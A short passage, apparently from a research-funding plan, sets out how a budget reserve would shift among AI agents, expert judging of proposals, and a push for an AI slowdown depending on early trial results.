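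These amounts should change with the results of the first trials. If agents win on problems with poor published methods, the reserve should go to them, along with some of the money for new hires. If they produce many proposals that experts can't rank, the reserve should go to judging them. If AI companies keep speeding up while none of the three groups makes progress on the hard problems, the case for spending the reserve on a slowdown becomes much stronger.
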